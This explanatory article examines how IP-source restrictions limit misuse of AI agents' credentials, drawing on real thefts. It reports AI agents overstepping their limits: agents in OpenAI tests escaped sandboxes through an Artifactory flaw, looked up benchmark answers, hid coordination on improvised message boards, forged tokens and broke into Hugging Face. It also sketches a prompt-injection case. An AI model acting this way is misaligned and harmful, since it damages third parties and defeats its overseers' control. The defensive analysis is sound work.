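Agents that run outside AWS may log in through another identity system and exchange that login for an AWS credential. AWS's *Use VPC condition keys to control federated access* explains that a policy can require this exchange to go through a particular VPC or endpoint. This limits where an agent can obtain the credential, but limiting where it can be used afterwards requires a separate rule.

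### Changes since 2023

AWS has since made it easier to approve many networks at once. On 29 August, AWS (2025) announced three condition keys that identify who owns the endpoint a request came through. `aws:VpceAccount` identifies the owner's account, `aws:VpceOrgPaths` the account's place in its organisation, and `aws:VpceOrgID` the organisation itself. With these keys, a company can accept requests from all of its own endpoints without listing them, including any it adds later.

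These keys solve Netflix's upkeep problem, but they let a credential work from more places than the 2023 method does. If a company checks only `aws:VpceOrgID`, a credential stolen from one agent's machine works on any machine that can use one of the company's endpoints. The keys also work with only some AWS services. AWS warns that applying them to an unsupported service can have unintended results, including blocking developers from using that service.

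AWS (2025) added `aws:SourceVpcArn` on 19 November. It gives the VPC's full AWS name, including its region, so a policy can accept requests only from networks in, say, Europe. AWS now recommends it over `aws:SourceVpc` for services that support it.

By May 2026, AWS's reference also listed condition keys for requests made through AWS's own servers for MCP, the standard for connecting models to tools. With `aws:ViaAWSMCPService`, an operator can stop an agent from deleting files or databases through these servers while allowing other actions. The rule can limit some use of the credential from inside the permitted location, because it depends on how the request was made, not where the agent is. It has no effect if the agent can call the service directly with the same credential.

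### Google Cloud and Microsoft

Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure have similar network rules for workloads, meaning programs that act without a person signed in. These rules mostly restrict access by network rather than by individual machine. Google's VPC Service Controls lets a customer draw a perimeter around a group of projects. Google then refuses requests to protected services from outside the perimeter, even when the credential is valid and has the right permissions. The customer can make exceptions for chosen addresses. A credential copied to another machine inside the perimeter can still work, as it could at Netflix.

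Conditional Access, a feature of Microsoft's identity service Entra, can block an application from obtaining a token unless it connects from approved public IP addresses. Entra checks the address when it issues the token, so a copy of the token may work elsewhere unless the receiving service checks the location again.

Microsoft's rule does not cover managed identities, which Azure gives to virtual machines and other resources so they need no stored password. These are the closest Azure equivalent of the credentials AWS issues to EC2 machines. An operator can instead put a network rule on the resource the agent uses. For example, an Azure storage account has a firewall that can refuse requests from outside chosen networks, though it accepts a valid credential from any machine within them.

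## How much damage does the restriction prevent?

A source restriction blocks thieves who use a leaked key from outside the approved addresses, so the damage it prevents depends on how much of the misuse comes from outside. Nobody has measured that share well for AI agents' keys, so the best evidence comes from a few real thefts. In the clearest case, in August 2025, thieves used stolen tokens to take data from many companies but got nothing from Okta, which sells sign-in and identity software. Okta says its address restriction stopped them.

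### A formula for what remains

Take all the misuse that an unrestricted key would suffer. Let *q* be the share that attackers attempt from outside the approved addresses. Let *s* be the share of those outside attackers who can still obtain an approved address, for instance by breaking into a machine on the network. The restriction stops the other outside attackers. It has no effect on inside use, which makes up 1 − *q* of the total. If every misuse does the same amount of harm, the share that remains is:

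**Remaining misuse = *qs* + (1 − *q*)**

The numbers in this table are illustrative, not estimates of real rates.

| *q* | *s* | Remaining outside misuse, *qs* | Inside misuse, 1 − *q* | Total remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.70 | 0.715 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

With *q* at 0.8 and *s* at 0.05, the restriction prevents 76% of misuse. If *q* falls to 0.3, the same restriction prevents only 28.5%. A stricter one would prevent little more, because 70% of the misuse would remain even if no outside attacker could obtain an approved address.

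The assumption of equal harm probably makes the restriction look more effective than it is. Someone who controls the agent's machine can often reach its files and other keys too, so inside misuse may do more harm. If each inside misuse does three times as much harm as an outside one, with *q* at 0.8 and *s* at 0.05, the total harm is 0.8 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.4 units without a restriction and 0.04 + 0.6 = 0.64 with one. About 46% of the harm remains, compared with 24% under the equal-harm assumption.

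There is some evidence that *q* is high for ordinary accounts. Okta says in *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) that in the vast majority of account takeovers its researchers have studied, attackers used stolen credentials from networks that would be unusual for the real user. Okta gives no figure, and its researchers may have missed some takeovers from users' normal networks, which are harder to notice. A poisoned document can also lead an agent to misuse its own key, a form of inside use that a stolen password does not involve. For both reasons, *q* may be lower for agents' keys than Okta's experience suggests.

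### The Salesloft Drift theft

Salesloft, a sales software company, owns Drift, an AI chatbot for sales teams. Customers connected Drift to other services, especially Salesforce, where companies keep records about their own customers. Drift held OAuth tokens that gave it access to these services.

Google's threat researchers report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) that from 8 to 18 August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems. The attackers then searched the data for more credentials, including AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a cloud data service. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. Google later found that the attackers had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read a very small number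 of Google Workspace accounts.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations "potentially impacted" by the Salesloft Drift attack, which is a count of organisations at risk rather than confirmed losses. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* reports that nearly 40 companies had publicly disclosed that they were affected by the time it was published.

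Okta, a Drift customer, reports in *The Salesloft incident* (2025) that somebody tried to use a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce system and failed because the request came from an unauthorised address. Okta calls the address restriction the most important control that prevented the breach. The restriction took significant effort to set up, but it was possible because Drift had declared which addresses it used and Salesforce could refuse requests from any others.

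Google's evidence fits this explanation. Larsen and colleagues list 20 IP addresses connected with the attack. Eighteen were exits from Tor, a network that hides where a request started by passing it through several relays. An allowlist containing only Drift's addresses would block requests from Tor. The other two addresses belonged to the cloud providers DigitalOcean and AWS. Drift also ran on AWS, so a customer that had approved all AWS addresses, instead of just Drift's, might have let the attackers in from the AWS address.

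### Did the address check save Okta?

Okta was reporting on its own security, and it sells products that restrict where and how people can use credentials. Its account is more credible because it compared the failed attempts with the details Google had published and found that they matched. But nobody outside the company has published a check of its logs.

CyberScoop compares Okta with Zscaler, another security company that used Drift. The attackers obtained Zscaler customers' names, business contact details, licensing information and the text of some support cases. Zscaler's security chief, Sam Curry, concluded afterward that it is important to limit which addresses can make API requests.

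The comparison supports Okta's claim but is not controlled. Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July but planned to retire its token by the end of August, so the token was still active when the attackers used it. Revoking the token in July would have prevented the theft even without an address restriction. A controlled comparison would need many Drift customers that differed only in whether they restricted the token, and no such comparison exists.

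The attackers might also have passed Okta's check if they had tried harder. In a statement quoted by CyberScoop, Salesloft said that they got the tokens by entering Drift's own AWS environment. They then used the tokens from elsewhere. Requests from Drift's approved addresses would have passed the check, but Salesloft's statement does not establish whether the attackers could have sent them. Okta's experience therefore shows only that they did not use an approved address. It would be stronger evidence about *s* if we knew that they had no way to get one.

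The attackers had little reason to look for a way around the restriction. David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, told CyberScoop that the company saw a "short burst of attempts" and that the attackers "were not persistent". He suspects that a single script tried all the tokens at once. An attacker with hundreds of other companies to try loses almost nothing when one refuses a token. If every Drift customer had restricted its token, the attackers would have had a much stronger reason to work from inside Drift's network. A company that adopts the restriction before others do may therefore get more protection than it would if everyone used it.

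The Gainsight theft later that year provides less evidence. Gainsight sells software for managing customer relationships and, like Drift, held tokens for its customers' Salesforce systems. From late October 2025, attackers stole and used some of those tokens. Okta, a Gainsight customer, says the theft did not affect it. But Okta credits several controls, including single sign-on and logging as well as address restrictions, and does not describe a refused attempt to use its Gainsight token. An address restriction may have protected Okta, but the case doesn't show that it did.

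### Stolen passwords at Snowflake

In 2024 attackers used stolen passwords to take data from Snowflake customers. The passwords came mainly from infostealers, malware that copies saved credentials from infected computers. SecurityWeek reports that Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated, dated some of the infections to 2020. Mandiant and Snowflake notified roughly 165 organisations that they might be affected.

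According to National Law Review, Mandiant found three weaknesses. The accounts did not require a second factor, such as a code from a phone. The stolen passwords still worked, in some cases years after the theft. The affected customers had no network allowlists to limit access to trusted locations.

An allowlist would probably have helped. According to TechRepublic's *Snowflake Users Targeted for Data Theft and Extortion*, the attackers connected mainly through the commercial VPN services Mullvad and Private Internet Access, whose addresses a company would have no reason to allow. But a second factor or a new password could also have stopped them, so the case can't show how much the missing allowlists mattered on their own. It would also help to know how many unaffected customers lacked allowlists, because if nearly all of them did, the victims' lack of allowlists is weak evidence that allowlists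 prevent damage.

Snowflake has since restricted one kind of credential by address by default. Its *Programmatic access tokens* (2025) introduced tokens that a program can use in place of a password. According to its *Using programmatic access tokens for authentication*, an account that belongs to a program can't create or use one of these tokens unless it has a network policy, which limits where requests may come from. A person can create a token without a policy but can't normally sign in with it. Administrators can turn off the requirement.

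This default matters when one theft leads to another. The Drift attackers searched their stolen data for Snowflake tokens. If they found one with a narrow network policy, they couldn't use it from their own machines.

Snowflake is requiring people who use passwords to add a second factor and is blocking passwords for programs altogether, but these rules do not require an allowlist. It originally planned to finish by November 2025, but its *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* now puts the final stage between August and October 2026. Keboola, a data company that works with Snowflake, points out in its notice *Action Required* that programs cannot use a second factor designed for people. For an agent's token, the approved network can serve as a second condition that does not require anyone to respond to a prompt.

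### Capital One

The 2019 theft from Capital One, a US bank, involved temporary credentials for a cloud role, like those that AWS gives to virtual machines. Martini (2019) sets out the FBI's case in *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)*. A misconfigured firewall let commands from the internet reach one of the bank's servers, and one command obtained the role's credentials. On 22 March someone used the role to list the bank's storage folders, connecting from addresses that Martini believed were Tor exits. Someone also used the role to copy data, and some of that activity came from a VPN company's address.

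The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) alleges that the defendant copied information about roughly 100 million credit card applicants to a server at her home. It also alleges that she stole from more than 30 organisations in total, using credentials obtained through similar firewall mistakes.

A policy that accepted the role only from Capital One's network would have refused the requests from Tor and the VPN described in the FBI's account. Such a policy was already possible, since Netflix had described one in 2018. But the intruder might have got around it by changing her method. The firewall mistake also let her run commands on the bank's server, and if she could have made the storage requests from there, they would have come from an approved location.

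### An AI-led intrusion in May 2026

*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an attack that the security company Sysdig observed on 10 May. The attacker broke into an internet-facing server running marimo, a tool for writing and running code in a web browser, and copied two cloud credentials. The attacker then used stolen AWS access to retrieve an SSH key from the service where the victim stored secrets, and used that key to open eight sessions on another server and copy an internal database.

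In 22 seconds, the attacker made 12 AWS requests from 11 addresses belonging to Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' code on Cloudflare's network. Clark explains that spreading requests across addresses defeats detection systems that look for suspicious activity from a single address. An allowlist would still work because it checks each request separately. If AWS had accepted the credential only from the marimo server's address, it would have refused all 12 requests. A similar rule for the SSH key could have blocked the eight SSH sessions, which came from six Cloudflare addresses.

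But the attacker could also run commands on the marimo server, and requests from there would have passed both an allowlist and AWS's check for a single machine. In the formula, this attacker counts towards both *q* and *s* because the misuse came from outside, but the attacker could already have used an approved address.

Clark concludes that an AI agent controlled the later part of the attack. His evidence includes a note in Chinese among the commands, meaning "See what else we can do", and an attempt to read a database table whose name the attacker seems to have guessed. This is an inference by a company that sells detection software, based on one recorded attack. If he is right, it matters for *s* because a simple script may give up when a service refuses a request, as Bradbury's suspected script apparently did at Okta. Clark argues that an AI agent can instead read the error and decide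 what to try next. Attackers who use such agents may be more likely to look for an approved machine after a refusal, so past thefts could make the restriction look more effective than it will be.

### Time to revoke the key

The formula counts acts of misuse, but the damage also depends on how long a stolen key remains useful. Suppose malware runs on an agent's machine for two days before the operator removes it, and the operator doesn't revoke the agent's key until day 30. The attacker can use an unrestricted copy for all 30 days. If the service accepts the key only from that machine, the attacker loses access after two. (These numbers are also illustrative.)

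Owners can take a long time to notice a theft. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens 12 days after the first known misuse. Capital One learned of its theft 117 days after the intruder copied the data, when a stranger emailed the bank about a file on GitHub. TechTarget reports that some of the credentials the Snowflake attackers used had gone unchanged for as long as four years. In each case, an address restriction could have protected the data before the owner knew the credential had been stolen.

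Attackers can also move too quickly for revocation to help. By Clark's timestamps, less than six minutes passed between the first AWS request with a stolen key and the last session that copied data from the database. (The whole attack took about 69 minutes by the same timestamps, although Clark summarizes it as under an hour.) An owner would have had to notice the first request, identify the key and revoke it in that time. A service with an allowlist can refuse the first request without anyone having to act.

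Blocking the first request made with a stolen key matters because one key often leads to others. Sysdig investigated an attack that began with AWS credentials in publicly accessible storage and spread to 19 AWS identities. Once an attacker has obtained more credentials, revoking the original key may not stop the attack. A restriction that refuses the original key from the start prevents the attacker from using it to obtain the others.

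An owner should still revoke a key after the service refuses a thief's request, because the thief still has a valid copy. That copy will work if the thief can later send requests from an approved address or if the owner accidentally removes the restriction. Okta describes controls of this kind as buying time for defenders, which is reasonable if they use that time to replace the key.

### A refused request as an alarm

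A refused request can also warn the owner about a theft. Random guesses almost never produce a valid key. When a valid key arrives from an unapproved address, either someone has copied it or a legitimate program has moved to a new address, and both need attention.

The warning can come before the thief has done anything with the key, which Bengtson's log-based detector at Netflix could not guarantee. An allowlist also makes detection easier because the owner has already decided which addresses are normal. Okta similarly says that unusual requests are much easier to spot when a program connects from a stable location.

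One refusal can also help protect other keys. Suppose a thief copies the file of 12 keys described in the first section and tries the only restricted one. The operator learns from the refusal that the file may have leaked and can replace the other 11 too. If the thief starts with an unrestricted key, the operator may get no warning.

A refusal can alert the owner to a stolen key only if the service records it and somebody looks at the record. A useful record would identify the key and the source address, and would show whether the key was valid but used from the wrong address or didn't exist at all. Talos and OpenAI already use specific error codes for requests from addresses that aren't allowed. The owner also has to keep the list of allowed addresses current, because frequent refusals of legitimate agents would make a real theft easy to overlook.

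An address check can block an attack without alerting the company it protects. Okta's check protected its data, but the company found the failed attempts only when it searched its logs after learning that someone had compromised Drift. Zscaler, which had no such block, received its first alert from Salesforce a week after the data theft ended, according to CyberScoop.

An alarm on refused requests also detects only use of the key from outside the allowed source, because the restriction doesn't block requests that an attacker sends through the agent's own machine.

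## What can an attacker still do from inside the approved network?

An attacker who can act from inside the approved network can do anything the credential permits. A source restriction checks where a request comes from, so requests from the agent's own machine pass, whoever caused them. An attacker can also use a short time inside to gain access that continues from outside. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing did both while breaking into Hugging Face, the platform for open AI models.

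### What the service cannot tell

In the earlier example, the code host could receive the same request from 203.0.113.10 to delete a repository whether the operator asked for the deletion, a poisoned document led the agent to send the request, or malware sent the request with the agent's key.

An attacker inside the approved network can do only what the key's permissions allow. A key that can only read repositories can't be used to delete one, whatever address the request comes from. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends least privilege, which means giving each credential only the permissions its job requires, along with short-lived credentials and close monitoring. It argues that the remedy is the same when AI is involved.

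### An agent misled by what it reads

With prompt injection, an attacker can misuse the agent's key without obtaining it. Suppose a stranger posts a bug report on the operator's public repository, with a hidden instruction to copy a private file into the public reply. The agent reads the report, opens the file and posts it. The requests to open and post the file both come from 203.0.113.10 and use permissions the agent needs for ordinary work. The stranger's address doesn't matter because the stranger never uses the key.

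The restriction helps if the attacker tells the agent to reveal the key, because the attacker would then have to use it from outside the approved network. An attacker who knows about the restriction therefore has a reason to ask the agent for the file rather than the key.

Agents can also mislead one another without any outside attacker. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident lists messages between agents as one of the causes, because they drew other agents away from their assigned goals.

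### An agent that exceeds its task

Sometimes an agent misuses its access to finish its task, even though nobody has misled it. OpenAI describes a training run on 8 May in which an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so the task was effectively impossible. It tried and failed to make an internal server fetch the files.

Another agent was asked to publish a post showing a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had full control of the machine, and succeeded in using that control to change the time. Training rewarded the result, which can make such behaviour more common. OpenAI found that this kind of probing did increase during one of the training runs behind the model that led the July attack.

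An address check can't stop agents like these, because it is meant to let them through. But their instructions and surrounding software may greatly change how likely the same model is to misuse the same network access. When OpenAI later tested how often a model would attack systems outside its task, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons once the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. These experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI makes the models it tested.

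### Malicious software on the machine

Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread in 2025 through the JavaScript package registry npm, used stolen credentials on the victim's own machine. When a developer or build server installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for credentials. It used any npm tokens it found to publish infected versions of the victim's packages, which then spread to other people. It also used GitHub tokens to publish stolen secrets in public repositories.

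An address restriction on the npm token would probably not have stopped the worm from publishing packages, because the requests came from a machine the owner would normally approve. Such a restriction could have stopped strangers from using the secrets they found in the public repositories. Both judgements are inferences from how the worm worked. Most of the machines in GitGuardian's data on the second version of the worm were build servers. These often hold credentials for publishing software, so they would be on the allowlist for those credentials.

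### A server that sends requests for someone else

Many servers fetch things on request. For example, a chat service fetches a web page to show a preview, and a package server downloads software for machines without internet access. An outsider who can choose what the server fetches can send requests from the server's address, which is called server-side request forgery. The command that obtained Capital One's cloud credentials also went through one of the bank's own servers.

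An allowlist fails when a server at an approved address forwards requests from untrusted callers to destinations the callers choose. Some of these servers attach their own credential to the requests, so the attacker doesn't have to steal one. Others pass on whatever credential the caller supplies, so an attacker outside the network could send a copied key through the server and have the request arrive from an approved address. An operator can avoid this by giving such servers a separate egress address that is on no key's allowlist.

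OpenAI ran its agents in isolated environments called sandboxes, which relied on a server of this kind. The server, JFrog's Artifactory, supplied software packages so that agents didn't need internet access. According to OpenAI, agents had used it to reach outside addresses by 26 May. On 12 June, Artifactory sent a request to one of its own internal interfaces for an agent and returned the response.

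### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can build working attacks on software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The set included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved. OpenAI says that agents looked for the answers online instead of doing the work, and that they guessed Hugging Face might have the answers. The agents got onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory.

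The agents worked together through an improvised message board on Artifactory. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor for Redwood Research examined their behaviour in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face.

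Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the tests, according to a finding quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

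The agents used many credentials, and three of those uses show when a source restriction would have helped. The judgements about each are inferences, because neither company has published a test of what a restriction would have changed.

OpenAI gave many research workloads the same Artifactory credential so that they could install packages. Starting in May, agents used it to leave notes for one another, which didn't require a software flaw. On 26 June, they used the credential together with an unknown flaw to obtain an administrator's credential.

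A source restriction would not have helped here because the agents were in the environment where OpenAI intended the credential to work. Tying a separate credential to each workload would have made actions easier to trace, but each agent could still have misused its own. Narrower permissions might have prevented the notes. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July the agents had built another message board out of folder names, so restricting or removing one credential was not enough.

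On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could publish on the platform, and posted the tokens on the message board. The agents' requests did not come from the token owners' networks. Hugging Face's timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, describes an outside sandbox on another company's infrastructure as the base for the whole campaign (quoted in Willison, 2026, which has the same title).

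Narrow address restrictions would probably have made those 14 tokens useless to the agents. But each owner would have had to set one, and people who accidentally publish a token may be unlikely to have restricted it first. The intrusion might have happened even with restrictions, because the tokens let the agents publish a dataset that exposed flaws in Hugging Face's servers, and members of the public can also open an account and publish datasets.

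According to EveryWAN's account, the agents took temporary credentials from Hugging Face's machines and used them against AWS from external addresses for about six hours. The AWS policy that compares the machine a credential was issued to with the source of each request would have blocked those requests. But the agents could run commands on the machines, so they might have sent the same requests from there instead.

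**A key to the private network.** Hugging Face connected its machines through a VPN, and some of its source code was available only through that network. Tailscale (2026), which makes the VPN, says the agents read a store of 136 production keys, including a reusable key for adding build-and-test machines to the network. The agents copied this key to outside sandboxes and enrolled 181 machines over several days. Each received the same network access as a real build machine.

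OpenAI dates one enrolment to 22:59 UTC on 12 July. Less than two hours later, agents were downloading private source code through the VPN. The network-level protection on the code still worked, but it allowed access from machines on the private network, which now included the outside sandbox.

A restriction on the code service would not have stopped this machine, because its requests now came through the approved network. A restriction on the enrolment key would probably have blocked it earlier. Tailscale says customers can program an approval step that checks whether a new machine claiming to be a build machine has an address in the expected range. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026), a vendor's analysis of the timeline, says the agents connected from unusual origins but nothing on the route checked origin. Even with such a check, the agents might have reached the code through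 a machine inside Hugging Face, because they had full control of at least one.

### Access that outlasts the restriction

In the last section's example, the operator removes malware from an agent's machine on day 2 and revokes the agent's key on day 30. The source restriction ends the attacker's access on day 2 only if the attacker did nothing but use the key.

| What the attacker did in the two days | After the operator cleans the machine on day 2 | After the operator revokes the key on day 30 |
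|---|---|---|
| Used the restricted key | No access | No access |
| Created a new key with no restriction | Access from anywhere | Access from anywhere, unless the service revokes the new key too |
| Enrolled an outside machine in the network | Can still use the agent's key through the network | Still on the network, but the agent's key fails |

An attacker can use the leaked key to create a new one with a single request from the approved address. Many services treat the new key as a separate credential, so it works from the attacker's laptop if it has no allowlist of its own. A service can prevent this by copying the parent key's restriction to each new credential, as Talos does with derived tokens, or by refusing to create unrestricted keys.

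The agents obtained new credentials at both companies. On 26 June they created two administrator accounts on OpenAI's Artifactory server. At Hugging Face, they asked the system that manages its servers to issue new tokens, which Delinea says were valid for 24 hours and had much broader permissions than the server they had first entered. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

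A stolen signing key can do even more harm, because the thief can produce valid tokens on their own computer. This sends no request to the service, so the service has no source address to check. It can restrict the source address only when somebody presents a token, and only if it requires an approved address for every token, regardless of what the token contains. Otherwise the owner has to replace the signing key.

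OpenAI reports that agents stole Artifactory's signing key on 13 July. Six days later, agents running a different model found key material the first agents had left on the server and used it to make a new administrator token. With it, they could make another token whenever they needed one, so they didn't need to keep any software running on the server.

The agents also took a signing key from Hugging Face and used it to forge tokens. According to Delinea, investigators saw the agents use these tokens only to read their own private datasets. But OpenAI's report describes an agent downloading a 731 MB private file from a user's account with a token forged from Hugging Face's signing material.

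If an attacker enrols their own machine in the approved network, that machine satisfies the key's source restriction, even though the restriction itself hasn't changed. Cleaning the agent's machine doesn't remove the attacker's, and revoking the enrolment key may stop further machines from joining without removing those already on the network. The operator has to find and remove each machine the attacker enrolled.

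Binding a machine's network identity to its hardware doesn't solve this problem by itself. *Hugging Face Breach*, by Tailscale's competitor NetFoundry, says that an attacker with full control of a machine can use its hardware-bound identity there but can't copy it elsewhere. Tailscale also offers this protection, but it is off by default on Linux and Windows. The agents at Hugging Face didn't need to copy an existing machine's identity, because they had a key that gave new machines their own identities.

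These cases support a simple rule:

**Credentials that can create keys or grant network access need the tightest limits.**

Most agents don't need credentials like these, so an operator should usually keep them off the agent's machine. Where an enrolment key is unavoidable, Tailscale recommends one that works only once, expires soon and gives the new machine few permissions. For cloud machines, it recommends storing no enrolment key. Instead, the cloud provider confirms the machine's identity in a short-lived signed statement, which Tailscale checks before admitting the machine. Tailscale sells these features, but the incident supports its advice, since one reusable key admitted all 181 machines.

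An operator can also have the service report each new key, account or machine. The request that creates one may look legitimate, but the operator will know whether anyone intended it.

### Data that leaves under another account

Operators often limit an agent's outgoing connections to a list of approved destinations. The list has to include the services the agent uses, such as its model provider and code host. Malware on the agent's machine could use a key for the attacker's own account at one of those services to upload the operator's files there. The firewall allows the connection because the destination is approved, and the service accepts the key because it is valid. The restriction on the operator's key has no effect because the malware doesn't use that key.

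The agents at Hugging Face moved stolen material through public repositories on Hugging Face. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes two of these repositories. A threat-monitoring team catalogued 544 objects in them and retrieved 510, including stolen files and command output. OpenAI says the agents also sent instructions to the compromised servers through a public dataset. The servers only had to connect to their own company's platform, so blocking unfamiliar destinations would not have stopped this traffic.

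To prevent this, the provider has to check which account a request uses as well as where it comes from. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes one such check. The operator's network sends all traffic for Claude through a proxy, which decrypts each request and adds a header listing the organisations whose accounts it permits. Anthropic refuses a request from any other organisation's account, even if it carries a valid API key. This check complements an IP allowlist, which stops the operator's own key from working on other networks.

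The check depends on the proxy. Anthropic tells operators to have the proxy overwrite the header on every request, because software on the network could otherwise supply its own list. A request that reaches Anthropic by another route has no header and gets only the usual checks. The header covers only Anthropic's services, so the operator needs a similar control for the code host and every other shared destination. The header also doesn't stop data from leaving under an account the operator has approved. Shai-Hulud used its victims' own GitHub accounts to publish stolen secrets, and a list of permitted accounts would normally include those accounts.

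## Can the source address be forged, shared or taken over?

An attacker can rarely forge an approved source address over an encrypted connection, because the service's replies go to the real address and the attacker never sees them. Sharing an approved address is much easier, because many networks and online services send all their users' traffic through the same few addresses. An attacker may also be able to rent an address that the operator gave up but left on an allowlist. In every case, the attacker also needs a copy of the key.

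### When the address was the only proof

Security engineers have distrusted address checks since the 1980s. Berkeley Unix included rlogin and rsh, programs for logging in to another computer and running commands on it. A computer could have a list of trusted machines whose users didn't need a password, and it identified those machines by their source addresses.

Bellovin (1989), in *Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite*, explained why this was unsafe. TCP, the protocol that carries most web requests and remote logins, opens a connection with three messages:

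1. The client sends a starting number.
2. The server acknowledges it and sends a starting number of its own.
3. The client acknowledges the server's number, and either side can then send data.

A client that gives a false address never receives the second message, so it shouldn't be able to send the third. But Robert Morris had found that Berkeley's systems generated their starting numbers in a regular pattern, so an attacker who could predict the number could acknowledge a message they had never seen. The computer would then run the attacker's commands, because it checked only the address. Bellovin reports in *A Look Back at “Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite”* (2004) that Kevin Mitnick later used this method against the security researcher Tsutomu Shimomura.

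Bellovin's remedy, in RFC 1948, was to compute the starting numbers with a cryptographic hash, so that the numbers from one connection would not help anyone predict those of another. But he wrote there that the proper solution is cryptographic authentication, in which the client must prove that it knows a secret.

### Addresses in Kerberos tickets

Kerberos, a login system developed at MIT, used both a secret and an address. A central server gave each user an encrypted ticket containing the user's name, their machine's address, an expiry period and a session key. To use the ticket, the machine also sent an authenticator, a current timestamp encrypted with the session key. Steven Miller explains in *More on Kerberos questions* (1988) that the receiving server compared the address in the ticket with the one the message came from. Azure's signed storage links, described earlier, work similarly.

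The designers expected the address to add little security. Sommerfeld (1988), in *client name vs. client IP address*, wrote that it increased security "by a small amount", because someone reusing a copied ticket would also have to forge an address, which was slightly harder and more likely to be noticed.

In *Limitations of the Kerberos Authentication System* (1990), Bellovin and Merritt assumed an attacker who fully controls the network. Such an attacker can forge an address, or wait for the real user to connect and then take over the connection. They concluded that the source address added no security under this assumption, and that its main benefit seemed to be preventing immediate reuse of an authenticator from a different machine.

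The purpose of a source-restricted key is to prevent its use from a different machine. This mattered less in Kerberos because an authenticator typically worked for only five minutes, while a leaked API key can work for years. Most key thieves also have far less power than Bellovin and Merritt assumed. For example, nothing in the published accounts suggests that the attackers who tried Okta's Drift token controlled the network between Drift and Salesforce.

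Address translation did more than this criticism to end the practice. A machine at 10.0.0.10 would get a ticket containing that private address, but a server outside its network would see the router's address, 203.0.113.10, and refuse the ticket. In *Addressless tickets in 0.8.x* (2007), a mailing-list discussion about Heimdal, a version of Kerberos, Henry Hotz pointed out that most home users he knew had a $20 box that translated addresses, so putting addresses in tickets would effectively lock them out. Heimdal had just changed its default to leave addresses out.

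Windows 2000, XP and 2003 also did not request addresses in Kerberos tickets by default, according to ITPro Today's *Using Kerberos in NAT and DHCP Environments*. Russ Allbery wrote on the Kerberos mailing list that MIT's version omits them too, largely because of address translation. MIT offered a setting for adding extra addresses to a ticket, but Allbery doubts that address checks add meaningful security and recommends forgetting that they exist.

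An API key's allowlist avoids the mismatch that caused trouble for Kerberos, because the operator lists the egress address that the service will see.

### A second condition

With a source-restricted key, an attacker who forges the address gains nothing without the key itself. The old objection that an address proves nothing holds for rlogin, where the address was the only condition for access.

If the address check fails completely, the key is still as safe as an ordinary bearer credential. The operator is worse off only if relying on the check led them to give the key more permissions, leave a leaked copy active or otherwise neglect security. An operator can therefore follow Allbery's advice not to base a security model on addresses and still use them as an extra condition.

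### Why forgery rarely works

Forging the source address matters when the attacker already has the key. Suppose the thief at 198.51.100.7 sends the code host a message that gives 203.0.113.10 as its source. The code host replies to the operator's router, which did not open the connection and will normally drop or reject the reply. To continue without seeing that reply, the thief would have to guess the code host's 32-bit starting number. If the number is unpredictable, each guess has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of being right. Bellovin warns that some systems have used numbers from a much narrower range and advises against relying on them for security.

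Encryption provides a stronger barrier. API requests normally travel over TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. Before an ordinary TLS connection carries a request, the client and server exchange fresh values, and each needs the other's to compute the shared encryption keys. A thief who can't see the server's replies can't compute those keys, and so can't send the stolen API key in a form the code host will accept.

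Encryption also protects against the takeover that Bellovin and Merritt described, because someone who seizes an encrypted connection after it opens doesn't have the keys needed to send requests through it.

Addresses are even harder to forge from cloud machines. *Secure IP Address Allocation at Cloud Scale* (Pauley, Domico and colleagues, 2025) explains that cloud providers generally translate between public and private addresses themselves, which prevents one tenant from sending traffic under another's public address.

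All of this assumes that the service reads the address from the connection, not from a header that the client can write.

### Rerouting the replies

An attacker who can receive the replies can finish the handshake from a false address. To receive them, the attacker can control a network they already pass through, such as the operator's internet provider, or reroute them.

Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which blocks of addresses they can reach. If a network falsely announces a route to 203.0.113.0/24 and other networks accept it, some or all of the traffic for that block goes to the false announcer. An attacker who controls that network could then open an encrypted connection from 203.0.113.10. TLS doesn't prevent this because it usually authenticates only the server, and the attacker is connecting as a client.

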